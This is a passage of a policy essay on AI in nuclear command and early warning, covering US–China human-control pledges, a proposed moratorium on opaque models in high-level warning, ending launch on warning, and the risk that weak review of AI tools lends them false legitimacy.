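Literacy would help only a little. In peacetime, a president could ask which of the government's main beliefs about a rival depend on reports that AI selected or summarised, but could not notice that a report was missing if the software had never passed it on. Small Wars Journal (2026) uses the term "epistemic delegation" for a related problem, in which commercial platforms help determine which data military staff see and which threats look urgent.

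Reviewers could do more if they followed information through the whole system instead of testing one tool at a time. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study how AI in conventional systems might influence nuclear decisions. Disclosure is a sensible start, but readers will learn very little from an "AI-assisted" label if every report eventually carries one.

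A more revealing test would give the same original reports to two teams of analysts, only one of which could use AI. Both would regularly estimate the chance of an attack, and reviewers would investigate any growing gap between their estimates. In an exercise, reviewers could also plant a false report and count how many later assessments repeated it as fact. A gap would not show which team was right, and the team without AI might still rely on reports from an ally that used it. But if the two teams kept reaching similar conclusions and were equally good at finding planted errors, Shanahan would have less reason to worry.

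### What the pledges on human control cover

Governments have mostly responded to AI in nuclear systems by promising that humans will stay in charge. The table shows what the main statements leave out.

| Date | States | Commitment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Does not mention AI |
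| November 2024 | China, United States | Humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Does not cover warnings |
| September 2026 | China, United States | A channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications | Sets no rule for nuclear AI |
| November 2026 | China, United States | A human must be involved in any major military operation | No public explanation of how it would work |

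President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, made the 2024 statement at a summit in Peru, but it is not legally binding. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the September agreement, which followed a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump in Washington. Shanahan had hoped that meeting would begin to turn the 2024 principle into practical measures. The new channel could help, for instance by letting one country explain a malfunction to the other, but it does not limit what either country may automate.

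The only detailed account of the November understanding comes from the American side. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report on remarks by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent did not specifically mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks. Udinmwen (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

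A president who orders a launch because of a false warning from AI would still have kept the 2024 pledge, since a human made the decision. The 2022 wording is better for early warning because it covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. Shanahan notes that an early draft of the US-led Political Declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the final text does not mention nuclear weapons.

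In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), writing for the Arms Control Association, calls the human-control principle necessary but "insufficient" and objects that states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold each other to account. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, discussed the US–China agreement as only a starting point in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Even Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such an agreement, call it a first step.

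The pledge still has some value because it rules out a system that launches weapons automatically and gives diplomats a starting point for further talks. But states have no obvious way to verify it, because a satellite cannot show whether a person or a program made a decision. Horowitz adds that the states most afraid of losing their leaders in a first strike may be the least willing to sign.

A more useful pledge would cover the warning itself. States could promise, for example, that trained officers will examine the original data from each kind of sensor before a leader hears that an attack is under way. Outsiders could not verify that either, but a national reviewer could. If states made specific commitments like this and let reviewers check them, critics would have much less reason to call human control an empty phrase.

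### Keeping opaque models out of high-level warning

Paul Scharre, who opposed Mineiro in the CSIS debate, made many of the arguments that would support a moratorium. Nuclear command must meet an unusually strict standard because the weapons must always be available to the president and never go off by accident or without authority. Scharre argued that software that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time may be good enough for many jobs, but not for nuclear command.

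His most important argument is that crews could learn to trust a network over years of good performance in peacetime, only for it to fail in the unfamiliar conditions of a nuclear war. AI has improved so much since he spoke in January 2025 that his description of it as "completely unreliable" no longer fits many tasks. But better models do not solve the shortage of attack data.

Some proposals would restrict AI throughout nuclear command. Horowitz notes that GC REAIM, the international commission on military AI, has proposed legally binding limits, and the House of Lords committee wanted governments to ban AI from NC3 altogether. Formal proposals for a temporary ban on opaque models in high-level warning are harder to find.

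Such a moratorium could stop these models from judging whether an attack is under way, merging sensor reports into one verdict or summarising evidence for the president's conference call. It could still allow a filter that leaves every track visible to operators. The ban on a particular tool would end once it had passed agreed tests on unfamiliar data and deliberate deception, and once officers could trace its conclusions to the sensor readings.

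The ban would have to name the forbidden tasks, because people use "AI" to mean different things. Mineiro said in January 2025 that AI was already in use almost throughout NC3, including in certified warning systems. Eight months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. They probably disagree partly because Mineiro was using a broad legal definition that could include much older software.

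Opponents of a ban can reply that existing systems also fail. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 happened without deep learning, and banning a better detector would leave a less accurate one in use. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a temporary ban that lets the new tool run beside the old system, because reviewers could use that period to find out whether the new tool is better.

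Another reply is that rivals may not follow. This matters less for warning than for weapons. If China made its warning system more reliable, an accidental Chinese launch would be less likely and the United States would be safer. A state that waited would give up some accuracy and perhaps some time, but not a means of attack. Pre-launch surveillance is an exception because software that detects mobile missiles leaving their bases could also help an enemy target them.

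A moratorium would also be easier to adopt now, while nuclear AI is a low priority, than after crews and suppliers depend on it. Supporters should be willing to end it if a tool performs well under conditions chosen by testers trying to make it fail and improves the crews' decisions. Opponents should reconsider if trials alongside the existing system show that a network makes few mistakes overall but most of them in unusual conditions.

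### Forces that can wait

To reduce the harm a false alarm can do, Kimball also wants states to "move away from postures that call for prompt retaliatory nuclear counterattack". A state could rule out launch on warning, so that its missiles stay ready but its leader waits for physical proof of an attack. It could go further and de-alert its forces, which adds hours or days to the time needed to launch, for example by storing warheads away from missiles.

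Ending launch on warning could matter more than better software. The rate of accidental launches depends on how often a convincing false alarm occurs and how likely a leader is to launch in response. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such an alarm occurs once in 50 years and that the leader would launch one time in ten. An accidental launch would then occur once every 500 years on average. If training and review halved both the frequency of these alarms and the chance of a launch, the average would lengthen to 2,000 years. If ending launch on warning instead cut the chance of a launch to one in 1,000, the average would be 50,000 years, with no change in the software or the frequency of false alarms.

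The usual objection is that prompt launch deters attack. An enemy who knew that a country would wait might hope to destroy its land-based missiles, command posts and leaders before it could respond. De-alerting also creates a risk that, in a crisis, each side will rush to make its weapons ready again and the other side's warning software will misclassify this as preparation for an attack.

Supporters can answer that an attacker would still have to fear retaliation from submarines at sea. A state can also end launch on warning without de-alerting, which avoids the rush to restore readiness. This answer works well for a country with hidden submarines and communications that would survive an attack, but it is much weaker for a country whose few weapons are all in known places.

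AI could weaken the answer further by making hidden forces easier to find. Shanahan fears that reliable tracking of submarines and mobile missiles would increase the temptation to strike first. Horowitz doubts such tracking will come soon. Mobile missiles could move before a strike arrived, and underwater drones can't easily follow submarines because they have limited power and trouble communicating. He also warns that faster conventional warfare could push states towards launch on warning, the opposite of what Kimball wants.

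Horowitz's reasoning therefore supports part of Kimball's proposal, since waiting is less risky for a state that is confident its forces would survive. Some states might have to spend more on survivable weapons to gain that confidence, which could conflict with Kimball's aim of capping and reducing arsenals.

Leaders would still need good warnings even if the launch posture changed. A leader who wrongly believed a rival was preparing to attack might still strike first, and a false alarm could lead a country to raise its alert level and frighten the other side. Kimball therefore also asks for independent audits and for automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

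The disagreement over prompt launch depends heavily on whether enough forces and communications would survive an attack. Proof that an enemy could reliably track submarines would seriously weaken the case for waiting. Strong evidence that a country could still retaliate after an attack should persuade supporters of prompt launch that they are risking accidental war for little benefit.

### Could training and review make an unsafe system look safe?

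Training and review could do harm if they lead a government to use tools it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose suppliers offer 100 warning tools, of which 20 are unsafe, and a cautious minister who can't tell them apart approves 30. On average, six of those will be unsafe. Now suppose reviewers pass all the safe tools but catch only half of the unsafe ones, and the minister approves everything that passes. The country will then use 90 tools, including ten unsafe ones.

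These numbers are invented. The country would also gain 56 more safe tools, and a smaller share of its tools would be unsafe, but it would have more unsafe tools in total. The reviewers would have to catch at least 14 of the 20 unsafe tools to keep that total from rising. A mediocre review can therefore be worse than none if it replaces a minister's caution.

Approval could also change how crews behave. In the West Point experiment, describing a source as well tested made cadets more willing to follow it. Horowitz warns that states that trust warning software completely may cut the number of watch officers or remove them from the process. States could cite a certificate or a completed training course to justify such cuts, which would leave fewer people to notice a mistake.

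Whether this is a good reason to oppose training and review depends on what the government would do without them. If it intends to use the software anyway, crews are probably safer with training and a list of known faults. If deployment would be politically impossible without the review, the reviewers share responsibility for the result and should set a higher standard.

Supporters of outside review could answer the charge that it creates false legitimacy by pointing to tools that reviewers had rejected, restricted or withdrawn. A long record of approvals would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that every tool was good or that the reviewers felt unable to say no. A government could test the reviewers by secretly including a tool with a known serious fault among those it sends them.
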